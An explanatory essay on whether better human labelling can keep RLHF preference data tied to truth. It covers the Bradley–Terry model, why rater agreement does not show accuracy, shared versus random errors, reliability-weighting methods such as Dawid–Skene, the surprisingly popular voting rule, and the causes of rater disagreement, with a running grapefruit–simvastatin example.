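# Can better human labelling keep preference data tied to truth?

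## What a preference label records and what would tie it to truth

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on human judgements of their answers. A developer pays people to read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they marked. The method suits qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as clarity or tact, because most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers also use these comparisons for factual and technical questions, where one answer may be right and the other wrong. If a person marks the wrong answer as better, training pushes the model towards the error.

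### From two answers to a trained model

Raters (also called annotators or labellers) are the people who compare or grade answers. A preference label records that a rater judged one answer to be better than another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on several models. The question was who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was right when the model gave it, but the label does not record why. The rater may have known the president's name, or the longer reply may just have looked more careful.

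Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the pipeline that became standard, which they used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. It has three steps:

1. Raters write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 in this case), and the model learns to imitate them.
2. Raters rank several answers to each of a larger set of prompts (about 33,000). Ouyang and colleagues showed between four and nine answers at a time, so one ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, its prediction of how highly raters would score that answer.
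3. The language model answers prompts (about 31,000), the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. A penalty keeps it close to its starting point.

In the last step, the reward model grades the answers in place of human raters, using only what it learned from their labels. Some newer methods, of which direct preference optimisation is the best known, fit the language model directly to the pairs without a separate reward model, but they depend on the same labels.

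What converts labels into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score, the reward r, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference d = r(A) − r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. If A has a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5, then d is 1 and raters should prefer A about 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The training algorithm looks for the rewards that would make the raters' actual choices most likely. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, the best fit gives A a reward about 1 higher than B's, and if 73 chose B, it gives B the higher reward by the same amount.

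This calculation doesn't measure correctness. It also has no absolute standard, since adding ten points to every reward would leave all the predictions unchanged. If both answers in a pair are false, one still counts as the winner. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, points out that the single number combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the effects of the rater's culture and the design of the screen. He says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, as with two short poems about a goldfish. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, they can use that check instead. But many questions have a right answer that no program can check, and for these the human label has to serve as the test of correctness.

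### The running example: grapefruit juice and a statin

Suppose a user takes simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and asks whether they can still drink grapefruit juice. Answer A advises against it. It explains that the juice can raise the amount of drug in the blood and that the effect depends on the person and on how much they drink, and it suggests asking a pharmacist. Answer B is shorter and more certain. It says that the user can drink as much as they like, and that the juice and the tablet cannot interact if taken three hours apart.

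Answer B is wrong, for a reason that is not obvious. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Grapefruit Juice and Some Drugs Don't Mix* that an enzyme in the small intestine normally breaks down part of the drug. Grapefruit juice can block the enzyme, so more of the drug enters the blood and stays there longer, which with certain statins increases the risk of liver and muscle damage. A small trial, *Duration of effect of grapefruit juice* (2000), measured how long this effect lasts. Ten healthy volunteers took 40 mg of simvastatin, once with water and at other times during or after three days of drinking three 200 ml glasses of double-strength juice a day. With the juice, their total exposure to the drug was 13.5 times the level with water. Twenty-four hours after the last glass it was still 2.1 times that level, so a three-hour gap between the juice and the drug cannot remove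 the effect.

Answer A's hedges are also well founded. *Pharmacokinetic Interactions between Cardiovascular Medicines and Plant Products* lists one trial in which double-strength juice raised simvastatin exposure 16-fold, and another in which a single normal glass a day raised it 3.6-fold. Pharmacist's Letter, in *CYP'n on Grapefruit Juice With Statins*, reports a continuing debate about whether patients need to avoid the combination. Researchers test raters against a gold label, a verdict they treat as correct and obtain by a slower or stronger check. Because of the debate, a gold label for "never touch grapefruit" would be open to dispute. The gold label here rests on a narrower point, B's claim that a few hours' gap makes any amount of juice harmless, on which the trial is clear.

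### What it means for labels to be tied to truth

Among pairs with one right and one wrong answer, preference labels are tied to truth if raters pick the right answer more often than not within each recognisable kind of pair, not just on average. A kind is recognisable if a reward model could distinguish it from the text. Examples include pairs about drug interactions and pairs in which the wrong answer sounds more confident.

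The threshold of one half comes from the Bradley–Terry fit. With enough labels, the fit gives the higher reward to whichever answer more than half of the raters choose, whether or not it is right. A majority for the right answer is only the minimum, because at 55% the reward difference is just 0.2, which other features of the answers can easily outweigh.

An average can hide a failure on a particular kind of question. Imagine 1,000 pairs, of which 900 concern general knowledge and 100 concern drug interactions. Raters pick the right answer in 85% of the first group and 30% of the second. Their overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the gold label, is 79.5%. But because a reward model takes the prompt as input, it can learn to favour right answers on general knowledge and wrong ones on drug interactions, where it would score the wrong answer about 0.85 above the right one. As reward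 models get better at distinguishing kinds of question, the labels need to be accurate on more of those kinds.

A sincere label can still be wrong. A rater who has never heard of the interaction between statins and grapefruit could read both answers carefully and honestly find B more useful. Removing careless raters would not remove raters like this one, and they would not be rare. *Hazardous Interactions Between Food, Herbs, and Drugs* cites a survey in Saudi Arabia's Eastern Province in which 62% of statin users knew of no interaction with grapefruit.

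User satisfaction is a different quantity again, and a click records whether an answer pleased someone when they read it. The person who asked probably hoped to keep drinking juice, so they would likely approve of B, which allows it in two lines. That approving click stays the same whether muscle pain comes weeks later or never. Developers do collect such clicks. Lambert shows a ChatGPT screen that offered users two answers side by side, and research demonstrations with a plain up or down vote.

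### What a rater is in a position to check

An answer is checkable if the rater can tell whether it is correct with the time, knowledge and tools available. Small changes to the grapefruit question can make its answer much easier or harder to check.

If the user had pasted in the prescribing information and asked what it recommends about grapefruit juice, a rater could quickly check the answer against the text. The table of interactions in the FDA's 2019 label for Zocor, a brand of simvastatin, includes the line "Avoid grapefruit juice."

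Choosing between A and B takes more work. The FDA's consumer advice confirms that simvastatin and the juice interact, but it doesn't cover whether a three-hour gap helps. The rater would have to find the trial from 2000, understand how it measured exposure, and notice that the volunteers drank far more juice than most people do. A determined layperson might manage this in an hour.

Now suppose the user is a seventy-year-old woman on a low dose who drinks one small glass on Sundays and asks whether that is safe for her. The answer depends partly on how much of the enzyme her intestine contains, which the FDA notes varies from person to person, and partly on a risk that pharmacists still argue about. An ordinary rater cannot settle this question, even with a week to work on it. A clinical pharmacologist with her medical records might get much further, so whether an answer can be checked depends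 on the rater and the working conditions as well as on the answer itself.

### Who the raters are and how they work

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. They screened candidates on four things: whether they flagged the same sensitive text as the researchers, whether they ranked answers as the researchers did, how well they wrote replies to delicate prompts, and which topics they felt able to judge for sensitivity. None of these criteria tested subject knowledge. Because of cost, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each.

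The instructions ranked helpfulness above truthfulness while the contractors were producing training data. For the final evaluations, the researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A rater who followed the training instructions could therefore have chosen B as the more helpful reply despite some doubt about its accuracy. The researchers generally told raters to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. But raters can only follow that rule when they notice a gap in their knowledge, and they might not notice one with B, which reads as if anyone could judge it.

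*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier OpenAI project in which raters compared summaries of Reddit posts. New raters went through paid training, where on some items they were told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before seeing the post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which brought out ambiguities. They then marked their confidence on a nine-point scale. The researchers paid by the hour regardless of output, which removes one reason to rush, but they kept only raters who met minimum standards of speed and agreement. The InstructGPT screen also displayed a running total of time. An hour with the pharmacology literature would probably not fit into such a routine. Summaries rarely require that kind of research because the rater can compare them with the post, but open questions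 put to a chatbot often come with no source.

It is hard to say how typical these arrangements are. According to Lambert, the instructions that labs agree with their data vendors normally stay private, and those for InstructGPT were among the first to become public. He puts a typical contract at about $500,000 and says that much of the early batches is thrown away while both sides work out what they want. Academic studies use other pools of annotators. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course, trained them for an hour and deliberately left "quality" undefined.

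### Why agreement does not measure accuracy

Papers on RLHF have long reported how often raters agree. The oldest figure below, from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), is not directly comparable with the later ones, which concern pairs. Its raters picked the best of several summaries, so guessing would have produced far less than 50% agreement.

| Source | Whose verdicts | Agreement |
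|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | a rater and an author | 38% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | raters and researchers | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | researchers with one another | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | researchers who had discussed the cases | about 95% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | screened raters who produced training data | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | raters hired without a screening test | 77.3% |

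Stiennon and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean how often their raters chose the summary that the researchers preferred. That was a reasonable target for a project that defined a good summary by the researchers' own judgement, but it is not a gold label in the sense needed here, and the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. The jump to 95% after discussion may have come from correcting mistakes or from the more persuasive colleague winning. In the InstructGPT figures, raters who had passed no screening test agreed with one another more often than those who had.

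The grapefruit pair shows that raters can agree often even when most of them are wrong. If 85% of raters choose B, the wrong answer, two raters drawn at random both choose B with probability 0.85 × 0.85 and both choose A with probability 0.15 × 0.15, so they agree 74.5% of the time. That agreement rate is in line with the published rates, but accuracy is 15%. If 85% chose A instead, agreement would still be 74.5%, but accuracy would be 85%.

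If a share q of the raters would pick the right answer, two of them agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which stays the same if q and 1 − q are swapped. On a set of pairs that each have one right answer, an agreement rate of 72.6% is therefore compatible with any average accuracy between 16% and 84%. Although low agreement limits how high accuracy can be, high agreement cannot rule out a misconception that most of the raters share. To check for one, researchers need evidence from outside the pool of raters, such as the blood measurements in the simvastatin trial.

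## Which rating errors averaging can repair and which it cannot

A rater who misreads an answer at the end of a long day makes a random error, one unrelated to how other raters judge the same pair. Extra labels can repair it, because the raters who read correctly will usually outvote the one who slipped. A shared error is a mistake that most raters make on the same item for the same reason, such as picking Answer B because they believe that waiting a few hours makes grapefruit juice harmless. Extra labels don't repair this kind of error, because each new rater will probably hold the same belief.

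### How random flips weaken a preference

Suppose 80% of raters sincerely prefer the right answer, and one label in five then flips at random through misclicks and lapses of attention. The right answer keeps four fifths of its own supporters and picks up a fifth of the other side's, so its share is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Most labels still favour it. If p is the share who prefer the right answer and f is the share of labels that flip, the recorded share p′ obeys

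p′ − ½ = (1 − 2f)(p − ½)

Random error shrinks the majority's lead over an even split, but it cannot reverse the order of the two answers unless more than half of the labels flip. In this example, the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry fit falls from 1.39 to 0.75. A developer would also have to pay for almost four times as many labels to establish the majority with the same statistical confidence.

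Random labelling errors average out even when each pair gets only one label, as most InstructGPT comparisons did. The reward model fits thousands of similar pairs at once, so the errors cancel out across those pairs as they would across several labels of the same pair.

The formula assumes that a flip is equally likely in either direction. If hurried raters tend to click on whichever answer sounds more certain, their haste pushes them towards B every time, so the error is no longer random.

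### Two pools of raters with the same accuracy

Imagine two pools of raters, each 70% accurate overall. In the first pool, every rater has a 70% chance of being right on every item. In the second, every rater has an 80% chance of being right on 80% of the items, but only a 30% chance on the other 20%, where most raters share a misconception. This also averages to 70% (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30%). In both pools, raters judge each item independently of one another.

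| | Pool one | Pool two |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one rater | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 78% | 76% |
| Accuracy of a majority of nine | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy with unlimited raters | 100% | 80% |
| Agreement between two raters | 58% | 66% |

With three votes per item, the two pools are almost equally accurate. With nine, pool one is ten points more accurate, and more votes would barely improve pool two. Pool two's accuracy peaks at just under 81% with about thirteen raters, then falls towards 80%, because further votes make the majority more likely to be wrong on the fifth item. A single rater gets that item right 30% of the time, while a majority of nine gets it right 10% of the time.

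Raters agree with each other more often in pool two, whose errors voting cannot remove, than in pool one. Two raters from pool two agree 68% of the time on the easier items and 58% on the remaining fifth, which averages 66%, while two raters from pool one agree 58% of the time on all items. A manager who chose between the pools by their agreement rates would therefore hire pool two.

Real raters probably fall somewhere between the two pools. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, for instance, a majority vote raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, but about one verdict in five was still wrong.

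### Weighting raters by their estimated reliability

A majority vote gives a careful pharmacist the same weight as someone who is guessing. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers. They applied their model to medical records, and researchers have since used it for many kinds of labelling.

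The model assumes that each item has one hidden true answer. It describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each label for each possible truth. One rater might say "A" in 90% of the cases where A is right, but say "B" in only 70% of the cases where B is right, perhaps because they lean towards whichever answer appears first. The method, called expectation-maximisation, then alternates between guessing the truths and guessing the matrices:

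1. Start with a rough probability for each item's true answer, such as the share of votes each answer received.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct and work out every rater's confusion matrix from them, along with how often each answer is right overall.
3. Use the matrices to recompute the probabilities. For each possible truth, multiply its overall frequency by the chance that each rater would have given the label they actually gave.
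4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose the final accuracy estimates are 90% for one rater and 60% for each of two others, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. On the grapefruit pair, the 90% rater picks A and the other two pick B. The first rating favours A by 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. The other two together favour B by (0.6/0.4)², or 2.25 to 1. The probability of A is therefore 9/(9 + 2.25), or 80%, so the model selects A even though most raters chose B.

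Raters' accuracies can be estimated without an answer key from how often the raters agree with one another. If two raters with accuracies a and b err independently, and equally often whichever answer is right, their agreement rate g satisfies 2g − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1). In the example, the two weaker raters agree with each other 52% of the time, and each agrees with the strong rater 58% of the time. Those three rates leave two possible sets of accuracies: 60%, 60% and 90%, or 40%, 40% and 10% with every true answer reversed. The labels alone cannot show which set is correct. Starting from the majority vote steers the method towards the first set by assuming that raters are mostly right.

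Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added the difficulty of each item. Their model, GLAD, gives rater i an ability α and item j a positive number β, which is smaller for harder items. The chance that the rater labels the item correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1 and 55% of the time when β is 0.1. GLAD estimates abilities, difficulties and true labels together, again by expectation-maximisation. Whitehill and colleagues asked 20 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment. GLAD's labels matched the verdicts of two certified experts for 78.12% of the photographs, and majority vote's matched for 71.88%. In a simulation with equal numbers of easy and hard images, GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of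 them, Dawid and Skene's model 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%.

The Dawid–Skene model's advantage over majority vote depends on how much the raters differ. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve annotators, two of them adversarial, in which annotators missed one category more often than they wrongly assigned it. With three labels per item, majority vote was 79.4% accurate and Dawid–Skene was 88.1% accurate. In a different version without the adversarial annotators, Dawid–Skene led by only about three points. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which majority vote beat both Dawid–Skene and GLAD when there were 10 to 20 fairly good annotators.

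### The same models in preference data

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied the Dawid–Skene model to two public sets of preference labels. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs labelled by 227 annotators, some of them domain experts. The other set, a version of HelpSteer2, has 11,824 pairs but does not identify its annotators, so the researchers treated all labels in the same position in the list as one person's. They allowed three verdicts (A better, B better, tie) and scored each rater by the average chance of giving the right verdict. Guessing would score 0.33. The mean score was 0.646 in MultiPref and 0.617 in HelpSteer2.

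Reweighting the votes raised the share of ties from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues dropped the tied pairs from training and gave the remaining pairs more weight when reliable raters agreed. The new labels usually produced better models. Llama-3-8B, trained by direct preference optimisation, had a win rate of 46.6% on Arena-Hard with the new labels and 43.7% with the ordinary ones. Arena-Hard compares a model's answers to difficult user requests with GPT-4's. For Qwen2.5-7B, the new labels lowered the win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%.

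These results show that estimated reliability can clean up a noisy dataset, but not that the models became more truthful, because the labels concerned helpfulness and a win rate measures which answer a judge preferred. Huang and colleagues describe the hidden "true preference" as a statistical summary of the votes, which need not be an objectively correct answer. They also found that many of the lowest-scoring raters had simply labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. A specialist who labels only a handful of pharmacology questions could easily be among them.

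### What happens when errors are correlated

Step 3 of the method multiplies the raters' probabilities together, which is valid only if their errors are independent once the truth is fixed. Suppose two raters, each 70% accurate, learned about drug interactions from the same website and always give the same verdict. A third, 75% accurate, disagrees with them. The method counts the pair's evidence twice, giving their verdict odds of (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4 to 1, which outweigh the third rater's 3 to 1. But their two votes contain only one piece of evidence, worth 2.3 to 1, so the third rater is more likely to be right. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a formal example with three AI judges, in which the method picks the opposite of the best possible label even though it has every judge's correct accuracy.

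In practice the accuracies would be wrong too, because the model infers them from agreement. In pool two, with many raters on every item, the model adopts the majority's verdict everywhere, including on the one item in five where the majority is wrong. Measured against those verdicts, an ordinary rater appears to be right 78% of the time, although the true figure is 70%. An expert who is right on every item matches the verdicts on only four items in five and so scores 80%, barely above the ordinary rater. A rater who always gives the conventional answer scores 100%. The weights were supposed to let knowledgeable raters overrule the rest, but they end up favouring raters who conform.

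GLAD's difficulty term cannot help because β is always positive, so making an item harder moves a competent rater's accuracy down towards 50% but never below it. The model could produce 30% accuracy on an item only if the raters had negative ability, but the same raters are right 80% of the time elsewhere. If 70% of them wrongly vote for B, GLAD will fit a moderately hard item whose true answer is B.

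Confidence weighting increases the damage from shared misconceptions. If 85% of raters believe B, five independent raters will all choose it 44% of the time. The weighting that Huang and colleagues used for their main comparison counts a unanimous pair about 1.8 times as much in training as an evenly split one, whether the raters agree because they know the answer or because they share a misconception.

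Some methods use evidence beyond the votes. Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, combined raters' labels with a classifier's predictions from the item itself, which helps when an item has only one or two labels. But they trained the classifier on majority-vote labels and weighted raters partly by their agreement with one another. If most raters are wrong about a kind of question, the classifier will learn their error. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how closely a rater's feedback can be expected to match what they would want if they could judge properly. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, this produced preference models that gave more weight to factuality.

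In principle, such an adjustment could repair even a shared error. If a developer knew that raters were right only 30% of the time about drug interactions, reversing their labels would make 70% of them correct. But the developer would have to learn the 30% figure from a source other than the raters' agreement.

### Test questions and repeated questions

Known-answer test questions can supply that information. The developer mixes pairs that already have gold labels into the ordinary work, without marking them, and scores each rater on them. The statistical models can use the same pairs. Whitehill and colleagues note that GLAD can treat known labels as fixed, which improves its other estimates and lets it distinguish a pool of raters who are mostly right from one whose raters are mostly wrong.

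Developers commonly use test questions to find and dismiss careless raters, but this would accomplish little in pool two. All its members have the same accuracy, so a pass mark of 65% keeps everyone and one of 75% dismisses everyone. Sorting the results by topic would be more useful. If a rater answers 100 test questions, 20 of them on the misconception's topic, and gets 6 of those 20 right, chance could still account for the low score, but the whole pool's combined score on the same 20 questions would make the problem plain. This works only for topics that somebody thought to test and could find a gold label for. A developer who shares the raters' belief about grapefruit juice would put B in the answer key.

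Gold labels are also expensive, and for many preference questions there may be none. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, start from the assumption that such questions usually have no true label. They ask instead how carefully a rater works. In their model, a rater gives full attention to a share η of the pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. If a share p of careful raters would choose an answer, this rater chooses it with probability

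ηp + (1 − η)/2

If a rater is careful 60% of the time and 80% of careful raters prefer an answer, the rater will choose that answer 68% of the time. Flipping one in five careful labels at random would give the same rate, so carelessness in this model is purely random error.

Even this quantity is hard to measure by audit. Liu and colleagues calculated how many of a rater's labels an inspector would have to check to tell full commitment from, say, 80%. On three of four public preference datasets, the inspector would need to check between 100 and 500 labels, because many pairs were close calls on which careful people disagree. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly audit of that size would cost so much that the company might as well have the experts do the labelling.

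The researchers propose showing some pairs to the same rater twice. A rater who guesses at random will give the same answer half the time, while a careful rater should nearly always repeat their verdict. If careful raters contradict themselves on 5% of repeats, a rater who judges every pair carefully will match 95% of the time, and one who judges 60% of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest will match 77% of the time. The check needs no expert or gold label, and it doesn't penalise raters for unusual tastes.

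Repeating a comparison to test a rater's commitment also cannot detect a mistaken belief. Someone who is sure that a three-hour gap makes the juice safe will choose B on both Monday and Thursday, and pass. So will a rater who reads nothing and always picks the longer answer, whose choices are consistent rather than random. Passing is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, and experiments have found attentive raters who missed factual errors.

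### What bonus pay can buy

A company can tie pay to either kind of check. Liu and colleagues compared two pay schemes in theory. One pays a base wage, plus a fixed bonus if the rater's score passes a threshold. The other, linear pay, rises steadily with the score. They measured how much worse off each scheme leaves the company than if it could observe the rater's care directly. With n checked items, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under linear pay. Quadrupling the number of checks therefore cuts the shortfall to about a quarter under linear pay, but only to slightly less than half under the bonus. They also proved that no contract can make the shortfall shrink at a faster rate than linear pay does.

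The theorems describe raters who choose how much care to take based on their pay. Pay might also lead a rater to spend an hour reading the simvastatin trial. It would have to reward correct answers, because raters can earn a bonus for consistency without looking anything up, and some of the test questions would have to take an hour to answer.

Paying raters for matching one another would be worse, because it would pay some of them to hide knowledge that most of their colleagues lack. On the grapefruit pair, where 85% choose B, a rater who knows B is wrong would match a random colleague 15% of the time by answering honestly and 85% of the time by choosing B.

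### Fatigue and mood as possible causes of shared error

The shared errors discussed so far come from shared beliefs. Working conditions might also cause them, if long shifts or distressing material push many raters' judgements in the same direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose this hypothesis and a plan to test it. They suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation, especially when a prompt concerns distress or loss.

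Their argument about averaging applies to any systematic shift. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters in an altered state, and that state raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the average rises by f × δ however many labels the developer collects. With 20% of labels affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. That 3-point change is too small to overturn a clear preference for the right answer, but it could decide close pairs, and it would recur wherever that kind of answer is compared with another kind.

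Correlation among raters is a separate problem because it makes a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200 who share an employer, a schedule and similar material, and assume a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within a group. A standard formula from survey research divides the number of raters by 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

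All of these figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, which is related work. The audit would control for changes in topic, instructions and the model under comparison, then look for preferences that drift during a session or shift across many raters at once after working conditions change. Finding no such drift would count against the hypothesis. The predicted bias also concerns emotional style more than facts. Tired raters may well check less, but it would take experiments to find out whether that produces scattered mistakes or a shared lean towards confident answers.

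### Asking raters what others will say

The strongest reply to pessimism about voting is a method that can overturn a wrong majority without an answer key. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person which answer is right and what share of other people will choose each answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that receives more votes than people predicted on average.

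Prelec and colleagues' main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large, historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered. On average, people therefore predict a very high share of "yes" votes. The actual share is a majority but lower than predicted, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer. Asking people how confident they were would not have worked, since both sides were about equally sure. Prelec and colleagues proved that no method using only votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even with ideally rational respondents.

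To see why the method works, suppose 60% of people would answer "yes" in the real world, where Philadelphia is not the capital, and 90% would in a world where it was. Respondents know roughly how people would vote in each world but not which one they live in, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. The actual figure is 60%, so "yes" gets fewer votes than predicted and "no" gets more. On any question with two answers, the right answer will likewise get more votes than predicted, as long as it attracts more votes when it is true than it would if it were false.

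The method could work in the same way on the grapefruit pair. Suppose 85% of raters choose B and expect 95% of their colleagues to do the same. The other 15% know about the trial and choose A, but they expect 80% to choose B because few people have heard of the trial. The average prediction for B is 0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 80%, or about 93%. B actually gets 85%, which is less than predicted, so A wins with 15% of the vote.

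Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, and it made 21.3% fewer errors overall than majority vote. The artworks are a real counterpart to the fifth item in pool two. An average art professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and majority voting counted this shared knowledge once for each of them. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

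The method reduced errors by 48% on state capitals, where the respondents were from MIT and Princeton, but by only 14% on general knowledge, where they were Mechanical Turk workers. The workers predicted a nearly even vote, between 40% and 60%, on 81% of the items, so their predictions gave the method little information. People who find the prediction difficult tend to guess 50:50, which moves the result back towards the ordinary majority. Of all the groups tested, the Mechanical Turk workers probably have the most in common with hired raters, so 14% may be the better guide to what a labelling company could expect.

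The guarantee also has conditions. Respondents must have a reasonable idea of how people would vote if each answer were true. Their private information must be independent given the truth, though shared knowledge, such as the size of Philadelphia, does no harm. The sample must be large, which would mean paying many raters for each pair. The question must also have a right answer. If raters choose the "better" reply, a surprisingly large vote for A might reflect an unusual taste for cautious prose, so a developer would be wise to ask them which reply is correct.

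The basic rule can fail when there are more than two possible answers. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) gives an example with three possible truths in which the most surprisingly popular answer is wrong whenever the first is true. Preference pairs avoid this problem because they have only two possible answers. For raters who rank several answers, *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) reports an extension that outperformed conventional voting rules.

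Above all, some raters must know something that points to the truth. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec explains crowd error in terms of widely known evidence and evidence held by small groups. The method draws out what the small group knows, so it cannot help if no such group exists. Suppose no rater has heard of the simvastatin trial, and the 15% who choose A just like its tone. B's supporters expect 80% of their colleagues to agree with them, and A's supporters expect an even split. B is then the surprisingly popular answer, because its actual share is 85% and the average prediction for it is only about 76%.

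## What disagreement between raters reveals

When raters disagree about a pair of responses, voting and weighting methods still produce one winner, but they don't show why the raters disagreed. What a developer should do about the disagreement depends on its cause, and four causes are common.

One source of disagreement is carelessness. In the PRISM dataset, one rater scored the same reply 91 out of 100 one time and 50 the other, though the reply only repeated the user's sentence. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, attribute this to inattention or confusion about the task. Developers can discard such labels because they contain no real judgement of the answer.

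Ambiguous prompts also divide raters. In one example from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server's qualities in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt for the user to type into. The user might have wanted either. In such cases, the developer should clarify the prompt or train the model to ask what the user meant.

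Sometimes raters understand the prompt the same way but have different tastes. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Some raters like detail and others like brevity, and neither group is mistaken, so it makes sense to model their preferences separately.

Finally, raters may disagree because some know a fact that others don't. One user in the same study wanted an algorithm for finding a generator of a group in number theory, and a model suggested the sieve of Eratosthenes. A rater who knows that the sieve lists prime numbers will mark this down, but one who doesn't may be impressed. Somebody then has to investigate which rater is right.

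The votes look the same in all four cases, because a preference label does not record the rater's reasons.

### What raters disagreed about in two datasets

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets that Huang and colleagues later reweighted, to find out how common each cause is. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair and could call a tie or say that one answer was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, so the researchers used the difference between the scores as the preference. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless all the labels were ties or slight preferences. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs met this definition.

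The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to test the scheme, and agreed moderately well.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
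| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements and broken output | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Factors such as length, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than rater error.

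Still, many disputes involve errors. If errors played a part in 14% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, they affected between 5% and 6% of all pairs, or more than 500 in each dataset. This is a rough estimate from small samples, and it covers only errors that raters disagreed about, so it leaves out pairs where every rater missed the mistake. The categories also describe how the answers differed, so a dispute filed under length may still include an incorrect answer.

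### What reward models learn from split votes

A reward model should predict a large difference in reward between two answers when raters agree on which is better, and a small one when they are divided. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 60:40 split corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.41. But developers often take a majority vote before training, which gives a 60:40 pair the same label as a unanimous one.

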